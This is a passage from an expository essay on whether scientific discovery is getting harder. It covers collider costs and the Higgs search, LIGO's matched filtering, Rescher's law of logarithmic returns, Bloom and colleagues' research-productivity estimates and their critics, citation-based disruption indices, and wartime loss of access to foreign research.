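Accelerators therefore show increasing returns when measured by energy, but their total cost still grows and progress has slowed. Tigner notes in *Does accelerator-based particle physics have a future?* that collision energies once rose almost a hundredfold every 25 years. They rose less than eightfold in the more than 35 years from the Tevatron's collisions of the mid-1980s to the LHC's present ones.

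### What the Standard Model predicted

By the 1970s physicists had assembled the Standard Model, a theory of the known elementary particles and of every force except gravity. It greatly reduced the cost of deciding what to look for. The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, required two heavy particles that nobody had seen, the W and the Z. To a first approximation their masses in GeV are

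M_W = 37.3 / sin θ, M_Z = M_W / cos θ

where θ is an angle that physicists had already measured by scattering neutrinos. With sin²θ = 0.23 this gives 78 and 89, and quantum corrections raise the values to about 80 and 91. Carlo Rubbia and others therefore knew that they could reach the W and Z without a new accelerator, by turning one that CERN already owned into a collider of protons and antiprotons. They found both particles in 1983, at the predicted masses. The first W signals were a handful of events among about a billion collisions.

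Physicists discovered the bottom quark in 1977, and the top quark had to exist as its partner. The top quark's mass slightly alters the behaviour of the Z boson, so physicists who measured millions of Z bosons at CERN could estimate that mass at about 178 GeV, give or take 20, before the Tevatron teams announced the top quark's discovery in 1995. The modern value is 173 GeV.

The Standard Model did not predict the mass of the Higgs boson, the particle linked to the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. But for any assumed mass, physicists could calculate how often the Higgs would form and what it would decay into, so they could test the possible masses in turn. They also had good reason to expect a discovery at the LHC, because the Higgs boson or a substitute for it had to appear at energies up to around 1 TeV. Without either, the calculated probability that two W bosons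 scatter off each other would exceed 100 per cent at about that energy, which is impossible.

Two teams at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on 4 July 2012, nearly half a century after theorists had proposed it. Only about one collision in several billion produces a Higgs, and only about two Higgs bosons in a thousand decay into a pair of photons, one of the clearest signs of the particle. Theory had narrowed the search to a small bump at an unknown position on a graph, but it had not made the collisions cheaper to produce.

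Later measurements of the Higgs boson show the fishing-out effect, in which the easier discoveries are made first and the harder ones remain. The Higgs decays into a pair of matter particles at a rate roughly proportional to the square of their mass, so physicists confirmed the decays into heavy particles first and reached the muon only recently. Quigg points out that about five in a billion Higgs bosons should decay into electrons.

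### No new elementary particle since 2012

With the Higgs included, the Standard Model gives sensible answers up to energies far beyond those of any planned machine, so physicists are no longer guaranteed a discovery. Many had expected the LHC to find more than the Higgs. Quantum corrections should push the Higgs mass far above its observed value unless something cancels them, and the favourite candidate was supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. Quigg recalls that some optimists thought the LHC would reveal it after eight minutes of running.

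*SUSY Highlights* (2025) reports no sign of supersymmetry in the most obvious places after several years of collisions. Experimenters have moved on to less obvious signs, such as supersymmetric particles that travel some distance before decaying. *Search for a new heavy scalar resonance decaying into the Higgs boson* (2026), from one of the LHC's two general-purpose experiments, looked for two additional Higgs-like particles through decays into four bottom quarks. It found no evidence of them and ruled out more of one supersymmetric theory.

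Quigg argues that each negative search guides theorists. He also counts 79 new hadrons, composite particles built from quarks, among the LHC's discoveries. By June 2026 the total had passed 85, according to CERN. Many combine quarks in ways physicists had not seen before. But all consist of known constituents obeying known laws, so whether discovery has slowed again depends on what counts as a discovery.

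Mediafax's *CERN oprește din nou cel mai mare accelerator de particule din lume* (2026) describes small deviations that LHCb, a smaller LHC experiment, has seen in rare decays. They may point to a flaw in the Standard Model but do not yet amount to a discovery. Britain has since decided to withdraw its support for an upgrade of LHCb. Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi are among the scientists condemning the decision in Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (2026).

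CERN switched the LHC off on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade, and it should restart in 2030 with up to ten times the collision rate of its original design. Collision rates have grown more steadily than collision energies. Physics Today's *Particle beams behind physics discoveries* reports that the collision rates of the leading machines have risen ten-thousandfold since the 1970s. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of events, so ten times the data makes a measurement about three times as precise.

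### The next collider

In May 2026 the CERN Council named the Future Circular Collider as its preferred next project. CERN (2026) expects a decision by 2028. The first stage, FCC-ee, would collide electrons and positrons in a ring 90.7 kilometres around. Its collision energy would reach only 0.365 TeV, far below the LHC's, but electrons have no known parts, so their collisions leave much less debris than proton collisions do. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) puts the expected yield at 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years. The LHC has already made more, but most are hard to pick out.

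The ring has to be so large because a charged particle on a curved path loses energy as light. The loss per turn is proportional to E⁴/(m⁴r), where r is the radius of the curve. An electron is 1,836 times lighter than a proton, so it loses about ten trillion times as much at the same energy.

The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates CERN's cost at 14.02 billion Swiss francs in 2024 prices, or 15.32 billion with four complete experiments. Civil engineering accounts for 6.16 billion. The estimate excludes staff, and running at the highest energy would need another 1.26 billion of equipment. Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* reports a funding gap of roughly 4 billion francs after counting a hoped-for European Union contribution and €860 million that private donors have pledged. A smaller version with two detectors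 would save about 15 per cent. If the Council approves the project, digging could start around 2033 and experiments in 2046. China has put off a decision on a rival machine until 2030.

Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026) reported that CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was visiting European capitals in October 2026 to ask for support. The outcome is hard to predict. The United States Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after construction had begun. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, thinks the Super Collider would probably have found the Higgs years before the LHC did. CERN paid for the LHC partly by cutting about 800 permanent jobs.

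The long-term plan is to replace FCC-ee with a proton collider of about 100 TeV in the same tunnel. Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) reports that FCC-ee would run until 2070, so a physicist who starts a doctorate in 2026 would probably retire before the proton collider produced a result. *FCC-ee* (2019) estimated that the proton collider would cost 17 billion francs in addition to the cost of the tunnel, including 9.4 billion for magnets.

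### Finding a known shape in noise

Detecting gravitational waves also took a billion-dollar instrument, but theory helped physicists more with the data. A passing wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles. Its strength is the strain h = ΔL/L, the change in a length divided by that length. On 14 September 2015 the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), a pair of detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded a peak strain of 10^−21 from two black holes that had merged about 1.3 billion light years away. Each detector has arms 4 kilometres long, so their length changed by 4 × 10^−18 metres, roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

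The detector compares light from two arms at right angles, as Michelson and Morley's did, but the effect it looks for is ten trillion times smaller than the one they sought. Construction began in 1994. The first version ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. Engineers then rebuilt it with better lasers, mirrors and protection from vibration. By the time the team announced the first detection in February 2016, the US National Science Foundation had spent about $1.1 billion on the project over four decades.

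The detectors also record distant traffic, earthquakes and the jostling of atoms in the mirrors. To find a wave in this noise, physicists use matched filtering. They take a template, the shape a signal should have, slide it along the data, multiply the two at each instant and add up the products. If the signal is there, the products are mostly positive and the sum grows in proportion to the number of samples, N. The products from random noise are as often negative as positive, so their sum grows only as √N.

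Suppose the template alternates between +1 and −1, the signal is one-tenth of that size and the noise has a typical size of 1. No one would see the signal on a graph. But over 10,000 samples it contributes 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 to the sum, while the noise contributes about 100, and the signal stands out by a factor of ten. LIGO's real calculation also gives less weight to frequencies at which the detectors are noisy:

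ρ ∝ ∫ s(f) h*(f) / S(f) df

Here s is the data and h is the template, both broken down by frequency f. The star marks a complex conjugate, which lines up the phases of s and h, and S is the power of the noise.

All this works only if the template stays in step with the signal, and general relativity supplies the shape. As two black holes spiral together, the frequency of their waves rises at the rate

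df/dt = (96/5) π^(8/3) (GM/c³)^(5/3) f^(11/3)

where M is a combination of the two masses. This formula covers the early part of the spiral. For the merger itself physicists have to solve Einstein's full equations by computer, and nobody managed that until Frans Pretorius did in 2005, ninety years after Einstein published them. Because each simulation is slow, physicists fit quick formulas to a limited number of them and use the formulas to generate templates. For the 2015 search they used about 250,000, covering different masses and spins. The best match was a pair of black holes of about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun.

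The first gravitational-wave signal was so strong that a program with no templates of predicted waveforms flagged it within three minutes. Theory made more difference to the second, on 26 December 2015, which was about a third as strong and spread over a second. The team needed matched filtering, which compares the data with templates, to detect it. Templates let physicists find this event without building a quieter detector, but they still needed the lasers, the mirrors and eight kilometres of vacuum tube at each site.

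### Rescher's escalation

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher offered a general explanation for such costs in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Researchers learn about nature by exploring ranges of energy, temperature, distance and so on. With a given level of technology they can reach only part of each range, and before long they have found most of what is important there. To find more they must push further, and Rescher argued that each step of equal scientific importance demands a much larger step in technology. He put this as a law of logarithmic returns:

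K = c log R

where K is the number of first-rate discoveries, R is all the resources spent so far and c is a constant.

If a field makes one such discovery each time its cumulative spending grows tenfold, then on a constant budget a discovery in year 1 is followed by others in years 10, 100 and 1,000. If the budget grows by 2 per cent a year, about as fast as a rich economy, discoveries eventually come every 116 years. Each discovery divides the output of further spending by the same factor, which is a steeper decline than any fixed value of φ allows.

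Rescher expected science to continue, but more slowly for as long as its resources failed to keep growing exponentially. Particle accelerators fit his argument well. Their costs have risen about ten-million-fold since 1931, and the most recent tenfold increases have led to few new elementary particles. But whether discoveries are of "equal importance" is a judgement, and counting hadrons would give a different curve.

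His law also describes a single line of exploration better than all lines together, because a new kind of instrument can start a line in which no one has yet made the easy discoveries. In the 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, discovered radio waves from the Milky Way while tracing static on telephone links, and Grote Reber followed him with a dish he built in his garden.

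LIGO was an expensive way to open a new region of observation, but results have since come quickly. A gravitational wave's strain is inversely proportional to the distance from its source, so a detector twice as sensitive can see twice as far and search eight times the volume of space. By the end of 2025, LIGO and its partner detectors in Italy and Japan had recorded more than 300 candidate signals. For now, improvements to these detectors bring increasing returns, whereas at the LHC ten times the data brings only three times the precision. The returns from gravitational-wave detection will probably diminish eventually too, as Rescher could argue.

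### Horgan's end of science

The science writer John Horgan went further in *The End of Science* (1996), arguing that relativity, quantum mechanics, evolution and the structure of DNA could be discovered only once, and that what remains is mostly detail or untestable speculation such as string theory. In *Contemplating the End of Physics*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit recalls that David Gross and Edward Witten answered Horgan that year by pointing to string theory and supersymmetry as the coming revolutions. Thirty years later no experiment has supported either, so Horgan was the better forecaster on this point. Woit also clarifies that Horgan predicted an end to progress on open problems, not that the problems would run out.

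Even so, two surprising discoveries came in 1998, just after the book was published. Physicists in Japan, watching a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water, showed that neutrinos change from one type to another and therefore have mass, although they are massless in the original Standard Model. Two teams of astronomers, observing distant exploding stars, found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Neither discovery needed a larger particle accelerator. Nobody has yet explained this acceleration, and Woit describes it as a single number that no one knows how to calculate.

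Chris Bolger, a reader of Woit's blog, suggests that "we are reaching the end of affordable physics", which fits the evidence better than Horgan's version. In the 2019 MIT Physics essay *Have We Come to the End of Physics?*, Frank Wilczek compares the Standard Model to a high plateau from which it is harder to climb further, and notes that physicists knew the principles behind today's technology by the 1950s. New fundamental laws may therefore cost more to find and have less practical use, which would make governments less willing to fund the search.

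Schwichtenberg argues that the machines themselves are part of the problem, because physicists who believe that only huge experiments can find anything will put their money into those and make the belief come true. Some physicists have already turned to smaller experiments. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) describes a shift towards modest searches for axions, very light particles that might make up dark matter, although these searches have found no hints either. In 2023 a group in Colorado used trapped molecules, in an apparatus that fits in a laboratory room, to test whether the electron's charge is slightly off-centre. They saw no effect, but the result counts against many theories with new particles above 10 TeV, which are too heavy for the LHC to produce directly.

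Small experiments have been more successful at finding new behaviour in familiar matter. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic that loses its electrical resistance at a higher temperature than any material then known. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov in Manchester used adhesive tape to peel graphite down to a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Woit would not count such work as a search for new laws. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the physicist whose article prompted Woit's post, argues that people can make a practically endless range of things with the known laws, and that new regularities emerge when many particles act together. Magnetism in iron is one such regularity.

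## Research effort per unit of progress in chips, crops, medicine and whole economies

Physicists disagree about which discoveries count, so they can't say exactly how much more effort each one takes than the last. Progress and research effort are easier to measure in industry and farming, where people can count the transistors on a chip or weigh the corn from an acre, and firms report what they spend on research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses such numbers to estimate how much research it takes to sustain a steady rate of progress. Their 2017 working paper of the same title explains the method in detail.

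They define research productivity as

research productivity = percentage growth per year / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the average earnings of university graduates. Suppose a country's spending on corn research rises from $100 million to $600 million while a graduate's earnings rise from $20,000 to $60,000. The money once paid for 5,000 researchers and now pays for 10,000. If corn yields still grow by 1.5 per cent a year, research productivity has halved.

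The economists divide research spending by wages because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy. If they corrected only for prices, research effort would appear to grow even if the same number of people were doing it. Dividing by wages also partly adjusts for ability, since less talented researchers usually earn less and so count for less. But the method treats money spent on equipment, such as a microscope, as if it were spent on salaries, so it can't show which has become more expensive, thinking or measuring.

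### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer processor doubles about every two years, or grows 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and add up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the period. Each doubling therefore needs 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year.

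The measured fall in research productivity depends on which research the economists count. IBM and Samsung work on much besides processors, so they used each firm's patents to estimate how much of its research concerned chips. Productivity fell eightfold on a narrow count and 26-fold on a broad one. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, because it was a young company that did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

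All these figures assume that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If output grows only with the square root of their number (λ = 0.5), the 18-fold fall shrinks to about fourfold, so the size of the change is much less certain than its direction.

Physics also gives a reason to expect progress in chips to require more research effort over time. The smallest features on a processor measured about 10 micrometres in 1971 and tens of nanometres or less in 2014. At that scale, electrons tunnel through insulating layers only a few atoms thick, so engineers had to find new transistor materials and shapes to stop them.

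### Crops, drugs and years of life

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while growth in corn yields slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. It fell 12-fold if research on pesticides and herbicides is included. For cotton, research productivity rose by about two-thirds on this broader measure, an exception to the published abstract's claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

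For medicines, Bloom and colleagues count the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, a number that has shown little trend. Drug companies' research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014. By 2007 research productivity had fallen to an eleventh of its 1970 level, but it then recovered to about a fifth. Counting approvals gives a cure the same weight as a slight improvement on an existing drug.

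To allow for importance, the economists also estimate how many years of life people gain when a disease becomes less deadly:

years saved = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, each cancer death shortens the victim's life by ten years, and the cancer death rate falls by 4 per cent, the gain is 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years of life per person, or 100 years per thousand people. The actual gain peaked at slightly more than that around 1990 and was about 60 years per thousand people in the 2000s.

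Spending on individual diseases is hard to trace, so Bloom and colleagues measure effort by counting either all scientific papers on each disease or only those that report clinical trials.

| | Growth in papers | Fall in years saved per paper | Growth in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold |
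| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Papers are a poor measure of effort, because scientists can publish the same amount of work in more pieces. The wide gap between the two counts for all cancers shows how much the choice of measure matters. For both cancer measures, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before declining. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder, so a single value of φ may describe the field badly.

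### The whole economy

A study of one technology will usually find that gains slow as the technology ages. Someone who studied only steam engines in 1900 would have seen slower gains and missed electricity. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for the whole American economy, where gains in new industries can offset slower progress in old ones.

Progress here means total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that remains after accounting for additional workers and equipment. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has grown 23-fold while productivity growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving every 13 years on average. The spending figures behind these estimates include software, books, music and films as well as research, and they leave out research done in other countries.

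Data on publicly traded companies show a similar pattern. The research effort needed for the same growth in a firm's sales, value or workforce rose about 15-fold in three decades. Part of this rise may be due to companies ageing, since firms often grow fast when they are young and then slow down. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study by Boeing and Hünermund found that research productivity was falling outside the United States too.

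### β and φ for each case

β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips it is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. As φ = 1 − β, φ is 0.8.

| | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 | −3.5 |
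| Soybeans, seed research | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 | −5.3 |
| Wheat, seed research | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | −5.8 |
| Cotton, seed research | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| American economy | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | −2.4 |

The β of 3.4 for the American economy comes from the working paper. Economists often quote 3.1 instead, which gives a φ of −2.1. Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because they measure its progress in years of life instead of percentages.

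Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubles, the percentage growth each researcher contributes falls to 87 per cent of its previous level, but the number of transistors each researcher adds rises 1.74-fold. In the American economy, each doubling of productivity cuts the absolute amount each researcher adds to productivity to about a fifth of its previous level.

β measures the loss in research productivity per unit of growth, and processors doubled their transistors more than twenty times while corn yields roughly doubled once. The table therefore does not show that corn is a harder subject than chips. Chip research looks so inefficient over time because the industry kept adding researchers. Strong demand for better chips made this worthwhile, and with β at only 0.2 the extra researchers still achieved a great deal.

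If research effort grows at a steady rate, the rate of progress settles at that growth rate divided by β. American research effort has grown by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s, so with β at 3.4, productivity can grow by about 1.3 per cent a year. *Draft for comment*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation. Under the formula, this is true as long as research effort keeps growing.

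### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the same transistor counts can imply falling or rising research productivity, depending on how an idea is defined. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the yearly addition in 2014 was more than a million times that of 1971.

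They are right about chips, and Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their β of 0.2 also implies an absolute gain of roughly 70,000-fold.

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues change their definition of progress from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips as a percentage increase, but in medicine they count additional years of life, because life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line. Crop yields have risen in a straight line too, but they measure those in percentages. If an economist always chooses the measure on which past progress looks steady, research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

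This is a fair criticism of the method, but it changes few of the results. If yields rise by the same number of bushels every year while seed research grows 23-fold, the bushels gained per researcher fall 23-fold. For medicine, Guzey and colleagues' own calculation in percentages still gives a 1.9-fold fall. They get a 1.2-fold rise only by assuming that life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. That assumption already builds in the idea that progress gets harder, because each further year of life takes more ideas than the last.

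They have a better case against total factor productivity, which they consider a terrible measure of innovation. It is the part of output that labour and equipment don't account for, so it also changes when a recession leaves factories idle or when customers move from a bad firm to a good one. Bloom and colleagues accept that some of its growth comes from such shifts.

β is almost certainly above zero. If research productivity had stayed constant, an economy that grew by 1 per cent a year in the 1930s would now be growing by 23 per cent, and no measurement error could hide a difference that large. The sign of φ is less certain. With research effort growing by 4.3 per cent a year, φ would be zero if innovation alone had raised productivity by 4.3 per cent a year, about three times the official rate. An error of that size is unlikely but more plausible, especially since official statistics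 measure new goods and free services poorly.

### More patents for the money

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure ideas by counting patents rather than inferring them from growth. They matched American patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers since 1977, which let them study separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

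By the 2010s, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research as in the late 1970s. Among publicly listed companies the ratio fell, which helps explain why earlier economists saw a decline. Listed companies' share of the patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70 per cent to about 30.

More patents need not mean more good ideas, so Fort and colleagues also count citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both measures rose relative to research spending over the whole period. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell back but stayed slightly above their starting level. This rise and fall fits the suggestion that a new field brings a burst of easy discoveries.

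They also followed individual firms as their research budgets changed. In the late 1970s a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research gained about 2.5 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it gained more than 4.5 per cent. But this measures only what a firm gains from its own spending. Their equation puts the effect of everyone's accumulated knowledge in a separate term for each five-year period, along with any change in patent law. If easy ideas were running out for all firms, the effect would show up in that term. Only 2 of the 18 versions of the term decline steadily, but one of them is from the most direct comparison, patents granted against research spending.

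Fort and colleagues also found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link had not weakened. The part of growth that patents and changes in employment did not explain declined after about 2002. The researchers conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back.

A patent can show that an examiner judged an idea new and that somebody thought it was worth the fees. Patent data leave out trade secrets, most basic science and many improvements in how people organise work. They also depend on what the law allows to be patented, which American courts extended to living organisms in 1980 and later to many kinds of software. Firms sometimes file several patents around one invention to keep competitors away, which is partly why Fort and colleagues exclude a firm's citations of its own patents.

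Whether their findings contradict Bloom's depends on how much each patent adds to productivity. Research spending in their data almost tripled and patents per dollar rose by half, so firms produced roughly four times as many patents a year. If each patent still raised productivity by the same percentage, growth should have accelerated sharply. It did not, so either the average patent now adds a smaller percentage or something prevents good ideas from spreading.

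The two sets of results can both be right if each patent instead adds a fixed amount to the stock of knowledge. If that stock doubled while patents per researcher rose 1.5-fold, φ would be about 0.6, and proportional progress per researcher would still have fallen by a quarter. The steady link with growth is also proportional. A firm with 100 patents needs ten more to enlarge its stock by 10 per cent, while a firm with 1,000 needs a hundred. The patent data are therefore evidence against the strongly negative φ that Bloom's figures imply for the American economy, but much weaker evidence against the claim that steady percentage growth requires ever more research.

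### Disruptive papers

Another line of evidence comes from citations. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised an index of whether a piece of work replaces what came before it or builds on it. In simplified form it is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. If the three numbers are 60, 10 and 30, D is 0.5. A score of 1 means that later researchers ignore everything the paper drew on, and −1 that they always cite its sources alongside it.

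*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk, applied the index to tens of millions of papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations in the first five years. The average score of papers fell by 92 to 100 per cent between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field, and that of patents fell by 79 to 92 per cent between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant as the total grew, so their share shrank. The pattern in chips is similar, with output holding steady or growing while output per unit of effort fell.

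Holst, Algaba and colleagues challenged the result in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so b and c are zero and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries are more common among older works. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents and found that most did contain references, which the database had failed to record. A plotting error had also hidden these entries from the published graphs of the scores.

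A small number of records with missing references can have a large effect on the average index. Suppose complete records always average 0.02 and records without references score 1. If 20 per cent of records in an early year lack references, the average is about 0.22. If only 2 per cent lack them later, the average is about 0.04. The index has fallen by more than 80 per cent although research has not changed.

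Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains statistically significant when they leave out works without references, and that their critics' own statistical model also shows it. They add that the critics' database has nearly three times as many of these faulty entries as theirs. The reply makes it likely that some decline is real, but the original figures probably overstate it because they included the faulty entries.

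Even a perfectly measured decline would be weak evidence that discovery is getting harder. Reference lists have grown longer, which makes later papers more likely to cite both a work and its sources. Some very useful work also scores low on the index. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which made density functional theory practical, scores −0.22, compared with 0.62 for James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA. The Kohn–Sham paper scores low because chemists who use it often cite the earlier proof as well. It reduced the computing needed for thousands of later calculations, so a low score may be a sign of successful reuse.

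### Harder discoveries or worse markets

An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that good ideas are as easy to find as before but harder to sell. If plant breeders produce better seed but farmers don't buy it, yields stagnate. The article cites a fall in the stock-market value of the average patent, and evidence that the most productive American firms no longer gain customers from weaker ones as they once did. Suppose one firm produces 100 units per worker, another produces 50, and each has half the workers, so the average is 75 units per worker. If the better firm's share of workers drops to a third, the average drops to about 67, although neither firm has become less productive.

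This could explain much of the recent slowdown in growth. It explains less of the fall in research productivity, because slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two in Bloom's 41-fold decline, and the 23-fold increase in research effort accounts for the rest. To explain that increase, markets would have had to worsen enough, decade after decade, to cancel nearly all the benefit of the additional research.

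Chips provide the clearest evidence that discovery is getting harder. Transistor counts kept doubling on schedule, without being held back by slow adoption or weak competition, but each doubling took more research. Difficulty may not explain all of the increase, because rival firms duplicate one another's work, and Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do "defensive" research to protect their position. The evidence from drugs is more mixed, since a new medicine has to satisfy regulators and usually has to improve on medicines that doctors already prescribe.

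The economist Benjamin Jones found separate evidence for the burden of knowledge. Inventors are getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams, as one would expect if they have more to learn. The way universities and firms organise research may also lengthen training and enlarge teams.

These measurements make it very likely that steady percentage growth requires more and more research, partly because of the nature of the problems themselves. They do not show that a researcher with today's tools achieves less in absolute terms than a predecessor did. In chips, today's researcher achieves more, and for the whole economy the answer depends on how well productivity statistics capture new ideas.

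## What happens when researchers lose or gain access to earlier work

φ gives only the net effect of past discoveries. To measure the help they give separately, economists look for events that suddenly changed what researchers could read or use but left the unsolved problems as they were. Simple comparisons can mislead. Papers that cite the best recent work are more likely to become hits themselves, but this may only mean that very productive scientists mostly cite one another. An article on VoxEU gives the quantum physicists of the 1920s and 1930s as an example.

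### Late journals and closed conferences

Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. The delay grew to about 500 days in 1917 and was still about 100 days in the early 1920s. For the British journal *Nature*, the delay rose only from 10 days to 27. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger took these figures from the librarians' date stamps for *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). The war had split most scientific nations into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists kept Germans out of many international conferences until 1926.

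The economists compared scientists whose fields had relied on the other camp's best research with scientists whose fields had relied on research from home. Before the war, for example, 32 per cent of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in step with the biologists'. Italian physicists, who relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55 per cent fewer than a field that had used only leading research from home. The estimates are based on 8,734 scientists and their papers in 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930.

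Most of the harm came from losing access to a small amount of outstanding work. The effect was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers, ranked by citations, as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether several other effects of the war could explain their result. The result held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. They also checked 6,500 obituaries and found that the affected scientists had not died at unusual rates. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers about as often as before, which suggests they weren't refusing to cite the enemy out of spite. They stopped citing the enemy's new papers, presumably because they didn't know about them.

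Two details make the interpretation less certain. Scientists who had relied on research from foreign allies also published less. Their decline was about half as large as that of scientists who had relied on enemy research, and the difference between the two groups is not statistically clear for the top 1 per cent of papers. Those who had relied on enemy research also had not caught up by 1930, although German journals were arriving almost on time by 1927, so late journals alone would not explain the length of the decline. Scientists had also lost the chance to talk to one another. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 and only seven from 1915 to 1918. The estimates therefore include the effects of missed conversations as well as missed reading.

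### Shared cells and restricted genes

Biologists often need physical materials, such as a line of living cells, to build on an earlier result. They can ask the scientist who made them, but the scientist may refuse or send the wrong cells by mistake. In the 1970s biologists learned that HeLa cells, which came from one cancer patient and grow vigorously, had taken over dozens of supposedly different cell lines, and this cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

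Public collections test biological materials, store them and send them to anyone who qualifies. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) studied the largest, the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia. Scientists tend to deposit their most important materials there, so papers linked to the collection would be well cited even if it had no effect. To avoid this problem, Furman and Stern followed three smaller collections that moved there for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance: two institutes were short of money, and one scientist changed jobs. They matched 108 papers that had first described the materials in these collections with 108 similar papers from the same journals.

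After the move, other scientists cited the papers 57 to 135 per cent more often than they otherwise would have, depending on the estimation method. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a rise of 70 per cent for papers in leading journals and 116 per cent for those in lesser-known ones, perhaps because biologists had trusted the lesser-known ones less. Some of the new citations may have replaced citations to papers about rival materials, although Furman and Stern chose specialised collections with few close substitutes. A rise in citations also does not necessarily mean a proportional rise in discoveries.

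Stored specimens can become useful long after they are collected, in ways nobody expected. In the late 1960s, biologists found a bacterium in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park and deposited it in a culture collection, with no practical use in mind. More than 15 years later, one of its enzymes, which survives repeated heating, became a key part of the standard method for copying DNA.

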